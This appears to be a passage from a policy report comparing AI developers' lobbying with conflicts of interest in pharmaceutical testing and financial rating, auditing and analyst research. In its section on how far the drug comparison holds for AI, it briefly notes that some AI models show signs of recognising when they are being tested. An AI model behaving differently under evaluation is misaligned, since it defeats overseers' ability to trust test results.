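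SB 53 was much easier to support. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The endorsement therefore fails the strict version of the binding test, though the law does prevent backsliding. The bill exempted smaller companies, and the biggest rivals had similar practices, so Anthropic could hardly have hoped to hurt its competitors much. The endorsement is good evidence that Anthropic wanted this law, but only weak evidence that it would accept one that was expensive to comply with.

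OpenAI stood to save money if SB 1047 failed, so a legislator could learn little from its opposition about whether the bill was good. OpenAI said that Congress should make such rules, a reason that would have been more convincing if Congress had been close to making any. OpenAI published a federal plan two years later, but by then three states had made their own rules, and a federal law had become a way to replace them.

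Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism": Congress would adopt the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and then preempt the states. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate each model before release. But it couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Yearly audits would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework was any good. So most of the plan would bind OpenAI to little more than it already did. The exception is liability for severe harm, which would have no general exemption for companies that follow the rules. That liability could be very expensive, but the plan states only one principle for it and no working standard.

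Khan says nobody can yet tell how much the plan would cost rivals. It doesn't say how large a developer must be to count or who would pay for the audits, which could add costs for any start-up that reaches the frontier. She also worries that companies might face neither state nor federal rules for a few years, because Congress could override state laws immediately, while methods for measuring loss of control don't yet exist.

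OpenAI's plan is public, so the third test needs a different, private document. One older example is a document *Time* published in 2023, in which OpenAI had argued to European officials that its general-purpose models were not in themselves high-risk under the planned AI Act. At the time of publication, Sam Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. The two positions can be reconciled because he mostly had more powerful future models in mind, but people who heard his speeches would not have guessed that OpenAI had made this argument.

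### When belief and interest agree

If a sincere company and a purely self-interested one would each have had an 80% chance of asking for SB 1047's amendments, the request doesn't help distinguish between them. Most of the lobbying record is similarly uninformative about whether a company is sincere.

Amodei could have weakened SB 1047 because he thought a mild law was better than a veto, or because it would cost his company less. He could want judges to control the blocking of models because arbitrary government decisions would discredit AI regulation, or because such a decision had just lost him two products. OpenAI could want a single national law because the dangers cross state lines, or because it would rather deal with one agency that can't block a release than with several states that might.

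Amodei's newest proposals are no easier to interpret. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, argues that AI companies must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as releases, and that he wants a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. These proposals are far stricter than the leaked draft. A speed limit would hold back whichever company is improving fastest, which could well be Anthropic, but it would also make it harder for companies that are behind to catch up. The timing is ambiguous too, since he published the essay after a month of criticism and just before the start of a Congress more inclined to regulate.

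Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". A company that wanted to use regulation against its competitors would expect the opposite. But lawyers fill this part of a prospectus with everything that might go wrong, so the warning shows that Anthropic thought slower growth was possible, not that it thought it was likely.

A few actions better help us choose between the two explanations. Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, after the House had passed it and before anyone knew it would lose by 98 votes in the Senate. The ban would have saved Anthropic money, and OpenAI was asking for federal law to override the states. Opposing the ban would have earned Anthropic some goodwill among supporters of safety rules, but a company that cared only about its costs would have kept quiet.

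Stanton also reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that it now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving later ones. If the delay is as described, the company loses time in a close race. That is better evidence than any of the essays that the company believes what it says, although outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

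Anthropic could still publicly support FRONTIER's standards for evaluators and offer its own provisions on security and containment as additions. This would be the clearest test of its motives, because a company that sincerely wanted the strongest law would have no obvious reason to refuse, while one that mainly wanted protection from the government would prefer its own draft.

### Whether the research shaped the lobbying

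Developers have used in-house findings as arguments. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that when Amodei opposed the ban on state laws in 2025, he cited Anthropic's tests of its own models and compared them to wind-tunnel trials for aircraft. But the company had favoured transparency before those tests, so the results illustrated its position and probably didn't change it.

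The Mythos finding is a better case, because two months after announcing it Anthropic moved from asking for transparency laws to asking for binding rules. Other events in those months, including an executive order on AI and OpenAI's plan, may have made binding rules look achievable. Still, a new result followed by a request for more burdensome rules is what one would expect if research were guiding policy.

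The finding had less influence on the draft that reached Congress. Cyberattacks are one of the draft's three grounds for blocking a model, but earlier laws already listed them as a danger. The draft's strictest conditions, on proof and on courts, have more to do with how the company was treated in June than with any experiment.

Research on the speed of AI progress had an even weaker effect. In August, Anthropic privately estimated that AI had nearly doubled the pace of the company's research. Its September draft contained provisions on automated research but no limit on speed. In October, Cimino explained that the company was still working out whether its ideas about pacing could become policy language, and in November it proposed a speed limit. A few months is a reasonable time to turn a finding into a legal proposal, but the offices that asked Anthropic for help in September got a text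 that lagged behind what its researchers knew.

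## Drug companies: evidence from firms that test their own products

Frontier developers have combined their three roles for only a few years, so their record can't show how much the combination distorts research. Drug companies have tested their own products for decades, and researchers have compared thousands of their trials with trials funded by others.

### Who tests and who decides

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States pays for the trials and usually runs them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the drug may go on sale. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, describe how the agency stops companies from submitting only their good results:

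1. The company registers every trial it intends to use in its application.
2. It states in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. This includes the primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the trial succeeded.
3. Afterwards it reports the result of that analysis, even if a different one would look better.
4. It hands over the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis themselves.

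This is close to the strongest remedy, because an outside body makes the judgment, but the company still produces the evidence. Doctors mostly learn about drugs from medical journals, which for a long time required none of these steps.

### How much sponsorship matters

Cochrane is an international organization that reviews medical evidence. Its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

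The review gives its findings as relative risks. A relative risk is how often something happens in one group divided by how often it happens in another:

RR = (share of sponsored trials that favour the product) / (share of other trials that favour the product)

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials (the relative risk) to favour the product in their results on whether it works. If 50 of every 100 other trials favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

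| Sponsored trials compared with others | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harm | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

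The sponsored trials did as well as the others on most standard quality checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards. They did better on blinding, keeping people in the trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. So someone grading the trials with a checklist would have trusted the sponsored ones slightly more.

Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship causes the more favourable results. But nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and a company that is good at picking promising drugs would get more good results even if it tested them fairly. Skill at picking drugs wouldn't explain why the written conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored trials, although only six papers examined this.

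Medical Xpress (2017) lists ways the reviewers thought a sponsor could influence a study, including through its design, its analysis and the choice of which results to report. Some of these are easy to miss with a checklist. For example, if a company compares its new painkiller with too low a dose of an old one, its drug will probably do better even if it randomizes and blinds the trial perfectly.

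Or suppose a drug does nothing, and the company measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company can then write up the lucky outcome as though the trial had been designed to test that outcome. It can also run several trials properly and publish only the one with the best result.

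Company-funded trials still mostly favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The full protocol was available for most of the 409 trials, but that didn't make favourable results any rarer.

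Animal research is a counterexample. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that company-funded experiments on these cholesterol drugs reported smaller benefits than other experiments did. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know if the drug works. Its incentives change once it is trying to persuade doctors. If AI developers behave similarly, the research they use for their own decisions may be more reliable than the research they publish. Even in the animal studies, 18 of the 19 company-funded papers drew conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, though that difference could be due to chance.

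### What the regulator's files showed

Publication bias occurs when a study's result affects whether it gets published, so the published studies don't represent all the studies carried out. It is hard to measure because unpublished studies are hard to find. In 2008, Turner and his colleagues avoided this problem by using the FDA's files as a complete list of trials. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

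| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive anyway | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 appeared successful, or 94%, but the FDA had counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's view, the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo on the primary outcome. Nine of them left that result out and two played it down, and all 11 presented a better result as the main finding.

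The researchers also compared effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between the average patient on the drug and the average on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so the drugs had a real effect, but the journals exaggerated it by 32%. If patients' scores on a depression scale had a standard deviation of 8 points, doctors who relied on the journals would have expected a benefit of 3.3 points when the full data showed 2.5.

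Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. If journals were partly to blame, moving the trials to universities would not have solved the problem.

### What changed after registration

The US government opened a public registry of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 an international committee of journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. A 2007 US law required registration for many trials and called for a public database of basic results.

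In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison with 30 trials of four antidepressants the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had faithfully reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and there was none for the two newest drugs.

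The improvement was uneven. The FDA had seven trials on file for vilazodone, one of the four drugs. Journals had published the two successful trials and none of the five unsuccessful ones.

The paper's list of trials also shows which ones had a public registry number. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, eight were registered. Journals reported six of those faithfully, and the other two appeared together in a paper that handled dropouts differently from the original plan and announced a positive result. Journals faithfully reported only one of the seven unregistered trials. These numbers are very small, and the unregistered trials may simply have been older, but the pattern is what one would expect if registration made results harder to hide.

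*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a much sharper change across 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded mainly by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later.

Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to name their primary outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, so without that rule researchers might have been able to report nearly half of them as successes.

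Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so they weren't testing drugs against stronger alternatives. Companies were also still involved, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some company money or donated drugs. But the switch to registration happened exactly when the later period began, so any other development around 2000, such as a shortage of good new heart drugs, could have contributed.

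These government-run trials also show that researchers with no product to sell may still pick the best-looking outcome. A developer's critics can't assume that a university would report the same experiment more honestly unless it also had to commit to an outcome in advance.

Enforcement of the 2007 law has been weak. In their follow-up, Turner and colleagues noted that the government had failed to collect over $5 billion in fines, and that many journals still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. They think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway.

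### The firewall between medical staff and sales

American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA hasn't approved it for, which is known as off-label use. Companies may not promote off-label uses, but they need someone to answer doctors' questions about them. Drug companies therefore have a medical affairs department that is supposed to be separate from sales. Its medical liaisons give doctors scientific information and don't sell.

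The separation is also meant to protect research. In guidance in the Federal Register (2003), the US health department's inspector general called research contracts "particularly suspect" if they began in sales or marketing, and advised companies to clearly separate the awarding of research contracts from promotion. In Japan, according to Maeda (2021) in *Medical Affairs in Pharmaceutical Companies and Related Pharmaceutical Regulations in Japan*, scandals that began in 2012 over sales departments' relationships with doctors led to the enforced separation of sales from trials of drugs already on the market.

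Warner-Lambert, the American company that made the epilepsy drug Neurontin, had a formal firewall that did little in practice. The FDA approved Neurontin in December 1993, but only for use alongside other epilepsy drugs. The company considered seeking approval for further uses, such as pain and bipolar disorder, but decided to sell the drug for these uses without approval, partly because approval could have helped cheap generic copies compete with a successor it was developing.

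The Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States* describes what happened next. The liaisons officially belonged to the medical department, but they worked closely with regional sales teams and had little supervision from headquarters. The company maintained that a liaison could discuss off-label uses only if a doctor asked first, so sales staff prompted doctors to ask. The liaison then presented the data, and the salesperson came back to close the sale. One internal message praised the results: "these medical liaisons definitely move some products."

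Marketing also influenced the research. In 1995 a company committee concluded that psychiatric studies "should be designed for publication rather than regulatory purposes". One company-sponsored study found that a placebo worked at least as well as Neurontin for bipolar disorder, but the company kept promoting the drug for that condition. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) traces the company's plans for publishing on four off-label uses through internal documents, which were available only because lawsuits had made them public.

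The off-label share of Neurontin's use grew from about 15% in 1994 to 94% in 2002, though illegal promotion did not cause all of that growth. Warner-Lambert, which Pfizer had bought in 2000, agreed in 2004 to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004). The investigation began when a former liaison, David Franklin, sued on the government's behalf. Franklin had a doctorate in biochemistry, but the company had told him to present himself as a neurology specialist. The law entitled him to about $24.6 million of the settlement. Because he had worked between science and sales, Franklin was well placed to see that the firewall had failed, and he had legal protection and a financial reason to report it.

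Whistleblowers have described practices like those in the Neurontin case at other drug companies. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011) analysed 41 whistleblower complaints in cases the government had taken up. In 19 of the 37 complaints that described practices inside a company, whistleblowers alleged that staff outside sales, such as company doctors and scientists, had taken part in the marketing. In 16 complaints, they described warnings from company lawyers that were only for show. These were allegations, mostly about companies that later settled, so they don't show how often firewalls fail, but they do show that a written rule can exist alongside pay and targets that reward people for breaking it.

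This firewall is still under pressure. Four professional bodies warned in *Promoting Best Practices for Medical Science Liaisons* that jobs combining medical affairs with sales "muddy the waters". None of this evidence compares companies that have strict firewalls with similar companies that don't, so it can't show how much a well-kept firewall helps. An AI developer that puts its researchers and lobbyists in separate departments has the kind of separation Warner-Lambert had on paper, so outsiders would learn more from knowing who sets the researchers' targets and who sees their results first.

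### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best evidence for having an independent decision-maker comes from companies that reported the same trials to both the FDA and journals. The FDA, which had the trial plans, the raw data and the power to refuse approval, judged about half of the older antidepressant trials successful. Journals had none of these, and nearly all the trials they published looked successful. The FDA also turned down Warner-Lambert's application to market Neurontin as a stand-alone treatment for epilepsy, after one of two trials failed to show that it worked.

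But the FDA's access to the data didn't automatically help anyone else. Turner's team had to get paper copies of the FDA's reviews of the eight older antidepressants from colleagues who had obtained them under freedom-of-information law. Doctors had been prescribing some of these drugs since the late 1980s. Similarly, an AI regulator that saw every test but published little could make good decisions itself while leaving legislators and customers misled.

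The evidence for registration is also fairly good, though it comes from comparisons over time, not experiments. But registering a trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that only 36% of registered trials from 2007, the year the law called for a results database, had posted their results, though this was a clear improvement on earlier years.

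Access to the underlying data allowed the FDA to check companies' analyses and Turner's team to measure the bias. Such access is still rare outside regulatory agencies. Data were available to others for only five of the 409 highly cited trials from 2019 to 2022.

Antidepressant reporting improved while companies kept doing the research. They were the only funders of 303 of those 409 trials. The improvement supports trying registration and outside review before splitting up a company, but it doesn't show that splitting would fail, because the drug industry provides no test of it.

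### How far the comparison holds for AI

Drug trials have measures that most specialists accept. The heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes, or measured things like blood pressure. There is no accepted measure of how likely an AI model is to deceive its developer, and safety benchmarks with the same label often give conflicting results. Even if developers had to register a primary outcome, they could choose one that their model was sure to pass. Some AI models also show signs of knowing when they are being tested, which a drug cannot do.

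Drug companies give the FDA their raw data because they can't legally market a drug without its approval. The United States has no agency that licenses AI models, and AI developers mostly choose which outsiders get access and can often redact what those outsiders publish. Journals can apply pressure too. Registrations of drug trials rose by 73% in five months in 2005 after journal editors made registration a condition of publication. But drug companies needed the journals' prestige to persuade doctors, while AI developers can publish important safety findings on their own websites.

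Much AI safety research is also exploratory. Nobody could have registered in advance that a model would find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Registration suits tests that help decide whether a model is safe to release, because the developer can name the test, the main measure and the passing score beforehand. Registration would have to be fast, since developers can release several models in the time one drug trial takes.

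The drug evidence is also weakest on harm, the main subject of AI safety research. Cochrane's estimate of how sponsorship affects findings on whether a product works comes from 25 papers, but its estimate for findings on harm comes from only four. Those data are consistent with sponsored trials reporting favourable results on harm anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often as other trials. A drug company almost always wants its trial to find little harm, while an AI developer can gain from findings that either reassure or alarm. So even a reader who expects sponsorship bias in a developer's research can't always tell which way to correct for it.

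## Finance: evidence from rating agencies, analysts and auditors

Drug companies test their own products, but a government agency decides whether they may sell them. Investors rely mostly on private evaluators, such as credit rating agencies, bank analysts and auditors, who often have a commercial reason to please the companies they evaluate. All three groups have had large scandals. Regulators usually responded with firewalls, without changing how the evaluators were funded, so finance is a good test of how much firewalls can do by themselves.

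### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating grades a borrower from AAA down to D on how likely it is to repay. The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they switched to the issuer-pays model, charging the companies that sold the bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2009), in *Reputation and competition*, note that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings without paying for them. By 2008 S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or $425,000 on a billion dollars.

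A company with a higher rating can borrow at a lower interest rate. It also has more potential lenders, because some insurers and pension funds are not allowed to buy bonds rated below BBB.

Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years only Moody's charged them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this period to test whether the source of the fee affected the rating. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds during those years. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

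Their comparison amounts to this:

effect of the switch = (change in S&P's average rating) − (change in Moody's average rating)

Suppose S&P's average rating rises from 7.0 to 7.1, on a scale where one point is one rating category. Over the same years, Moody's average falls from 7.2 to 7.1 because the economy is getting worse. Without the switch, S&P's average would probably have fallen by 0.1 too, so the switch raised it by 0.2.

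Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category on average after it began charging issuers, which saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

The fee is a better explanation for the rise in S&P's ratings than private information. An agency considers a company's private information only if the company pays, so S&P might have raised its ratings because that information was reassuring, but then the ratings of other bonds should have risen as well. The comparison doesn't show whether the old ratings or the new ones were more accurate.

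*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that ratings paid for by investors can also be biased, in favour of those clients' existing positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who presumably noticed it.

Familiarity may also make a judge more lenient. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. An AI evaluator who works inside the same developer for years could also become more lenient, though they would learn more about the models.

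### The 2008 crisis

A bias of a fifth of a rating category is small, and the issuer-pays model lasted for more than thirty years before the crash of 2008. The model became much more dangerous when the agencies started rating huge numbers of securities built from home loans.

Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold the right to the repayments in slices. If borrowers defaulted, the lowest slices lost money first, so the top slices could get an AAA rating even when the loans were poor. That rating depended on an assumption about how many borrowers would default at the same time.

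For example, suppose a pool has ten mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if all ten default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If a fall in house prices would make all ten borrowers default together, the chance is one in ten. Until house prices fall, a rating agency could defend either assumption, and assuming independence would win it more business.

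Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. A chart used by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations shows the three largest agencies' annual revenue doubling between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion. Most of the increase came from complex products. A fairly small number of investment banks arranged these deals, so each bank could threaten to take a lot of work to another agency, unlike an ordinary company that only occasionally sold a bond.

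A Senate subcommittee concluded that "inaccurate triple-A credit ratings" were a key cause of the crisis, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate also released internal documents in which Moody's and S&P staff warned that the mortgage market was deteriorating. The agencies failed to act on those warnings. But many banks, investors and officials who received no rating fees also believed that house prices would hold up, so the fees explain only part of the failure.

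### A wall between sales and ratings

Congress reformed the industry in 2010 but did little about the issuer-pays model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, required agencies to separate ratings from sales. The SEC's *August 2014 Amendments to Existing Rules and New Rules* sets out the main rule, in force since June 2015. An agency may not issue a rating if anyone who helps decide it, or helps design the method behind it, also takes part in sales or is influenced by sales considerations. Small agencies can ask for an exemption. If a breach affects a rating, the SEC can suspend or revoke the agency's registration.

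A case at S&P from August 2017 shows how sales staff could pressure analysts through a firewall. An issuer had hired S&P to rate a mortgage security, and the analysts' preliminary feedback to the issuer contained a calculation error. Over five days, the sales staff who managed the relationship with the issuer pressed the analysts to stick to the mistaken figure. They sent their emails through the compliance department, as S&P's procedures required, but some still contained sales arguments. The SEC (2022) found that the sales staff had in effect taken part in the rating. S&P paid $2.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

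The firewall had some value here. Because of the rules, the pressure was illegal and left a written record, and S&P reported itself. But the issuer was still the customer, so the sales staff had the same reason to apply pressure as in 2006. One fine also doesn't show whether ratings have become more accurate since 2015.

### Adding a third rating agency

Many people hoped that competition would make the rating agencies more careful. Fitch had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P, but its share of corporate bond ratings grew from around 10% in the mid-1990s to about a third a decade later, which made it a real competitor. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

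As competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default.

The likely reason is that a good reputation is worth protecting only if it will be profitable later. For example, a hypothetical agency could make an extra $40 million by inflating its ratings, but investors would then stop trusting it and it would lose ten years of profit. If it normally makes $10 million a year, it would lose $100 million, so it stays honest. If competition has cut its profit to $3 million a year, it would lose only $30 million, so it would make more money by inflating its ratings.

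Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disagree. After adjusting for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have been higher anyway. Becker and Milbourn had tested and rejected several explanations of this kind, so the question is still open for corporate bonds.

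Evidence from complex securities after the crisis is closer to Becker and Milbourn's result. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* reports that new agencies gave higher ratings than established ones, and offers "suggestive evidence" that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained customers.

Competition has worked better among analysts than among rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which it reduced bias in forecasts of company earnings. Investors pay for those forecasts indirectly and usually learn within a year whether they were right, whereas an agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures. Evaluators that developers choose and pay, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill would allow, would be closer to the rating agencies, both in who pays them and in how long it takes to learn whether they were right.

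### The analysts' settlement

Big investment banks employ analysts, who tell investors which shares to buy, and bankers, who earn fees by helping companies sell shares. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, some banks published flattering research about companies to win their banking business. Ten of the largest firms settled with regulators in April 2003, and two more followed in 2004. Roland (2025), in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, puts the value of the Global Research Analyst Settlement at $875 million.

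The banks had to keep analysts and bankers apart, pay for independent research and disclose conflicts of interest, according to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A chaperone had to be present whenever analysts and bankers communicated. Other new rules applied similar principles to the rest of the industry.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared analysts' advice before and after these changes. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Overall, recommendations became less informative. Analysts were no longer more likely to recommend buying shares in their own bank's clients, but they were still reluctant to recommend selling them.

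Part of the loss came from the banks' response to the rules. Many replaced a five-grade scale, which separated "strong buy" from "buy", with a three-grade scale that did not. If an analyst rated 60 companies "buy" on the new scale, investors could no longer tell which 20 she would once have rated "strong buy". Banks also had to publish the share of their ratings in each category, which may have encouraged some to issue extra "sell" ratings for appearances. A law that made AI developers publish how many of their safety findings were alarming might likewise lead them to label findings alarming when they were not.

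The boom had ended by 2003, so analysts would probably have become less optimistic even without new rules. Still, the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the empirical studies and found that most linked the settlement and related rules to better recommendations.

The original bias may also have done less harm than people assumed. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) confirmed that analysts with conflicts of interest were too optimistic, especially during the boom, but found that share prices reacted as if investors knew this and discounted the advice. This is more encouraging than the coin-jar experiments, in which students who knew about an adviser's conflict still gave the advice too much weight. But professional traders have more practice than the students and largely set share prices, so an amateur could still lose money on a bad recommendation without much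 effect on the average price reaction.

The settlement's restrictions no longer apply. On 5 December 2025 the SEC announced in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that it had agreed to end the remaining restrictions if the court approved. Robert Cook, who runs the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American securities firms, writes in *Time to Move On* that the court has since approved. As of 2026, FINRA's Rule 2241 is the main rule separating analysts from bankers.

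Rule 2241 covers more than 250 firms that were not part of the settlement. It bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and it bars analysts from seeking banking business. Firms must still keep barriers between the two groups, but they can decide when a conversation between them needs a chaperone. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticized the end of mandatory chaperones.

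Cook replied with a 2014 case in which analysts from several banks improperly tried to win work on the same share sale. The settlement covered only some of the banks, and it hadn't stopped those banks from taking part. Cook has an interest in showing that FINRA's own rules are enough. Those rules hadn't prevented the behaviour either, but they did allow FINRA to punish all the banks involved.

### Auditors who also sell advice

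A listed company also pays the accounting firm that checks its books. By the 1990s the large accounting firms were selling a lot of consulting to the companies they audited. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, many people blamed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000, Andersen had earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left listed companies paying for their own audits, but banned their auditors from also selling them several services, such as bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running the internal audit. A committee of the client's independent directors must approve other work, such as tax advice.

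Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that consulting corrupted audits. They often look at "going concern" warnings, in which an auditor expresses serious doubt that a company will survive the next year. Clients hate these warnings, so an auditor with a lot of consulting income to lose might give fewer of them. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant relation between the warnings and either consulting fees or audit fees. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from an angry client.

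*Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* also reports no significant relation among 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013. But the 2002 law had already banned some of the most worrying services, so this result doesn't show that those services were harmless.

Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange did find that Australian auditors who earned higher fees for non-audit services gave fewer warnings to companies in distress. That could mean the auditors were protecting their income. The profession argues instead that other work teaches auditors more about a client, which could help them avoid unnecessary warnings. Frontier developers make much the same argument for doing their own safety research.

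Some studies may also be too small to detect the effect. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises this concern and adds that the harm might be limited to a small group of clients. Suppose a study covers 200 companies that are about to fail, and half of them buy a lot of consulting from their auditors. If auditors warn about half of the companies overall, the two groups' warning rates would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. If consulting fees suppressed one warning in ten, the study would probably miss it. Counting warnings also can't show whether an auditor looked less carefully.

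Britain tried a stricter separation after the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the four largest accounting firms to run their audit practices as separate businesses within the firm by mid-2024. Each practice has its own oversight board and accounts, and ties its partners' pay to the quality of their audits. It should not depend on continual subsidies from the rest of the firm. The regulator was also tightening its inspections at the same time, so it would be hard to credit any improvement to the separation alone.

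EY, one of the four, planned to go further. In September 2022 its leaders proposed splitting the firm worldwide into an audit partnership and a separate consulting company, which would have been free to sell to EY's audit clients. The leaders of the US firm stopped the plan in April 2023. A main dispute was over tax specialists, because auditors need them to check clients' accounts and the consulting business wanted them too. A frontier developer that tried to spin off its safety research would probably have the same dispute over researchers whose work serves both safety and the product.

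### From the dealers' association to FINRA

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) is the closest parallel in finance to a company with several roles. It owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. The dealers who traded there were among its members and held a majority on its board.

A dealer quotes one price for buying a share and a slightly higher one for selling it, and earns the difference. In the early 1990s prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers in many Nasdaq shares used only even eighths, so the gap between their buying and selling prices was at least a quarter. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the quoted prices would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been an eighth.

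The SEC reported in 1996 that the NASD knew by 1990 of facts pointing to this practice and failed to investigate it properly. The NASD seems to have worried about the wide gaps mainly because companies might move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange. It was also lax in punishing dealers who refused to honour their quotes or reported trades late. In New York, committees made up largely of people from dealers' firms delayed membership applications from firms likely to trade in ways the dealers disliked.

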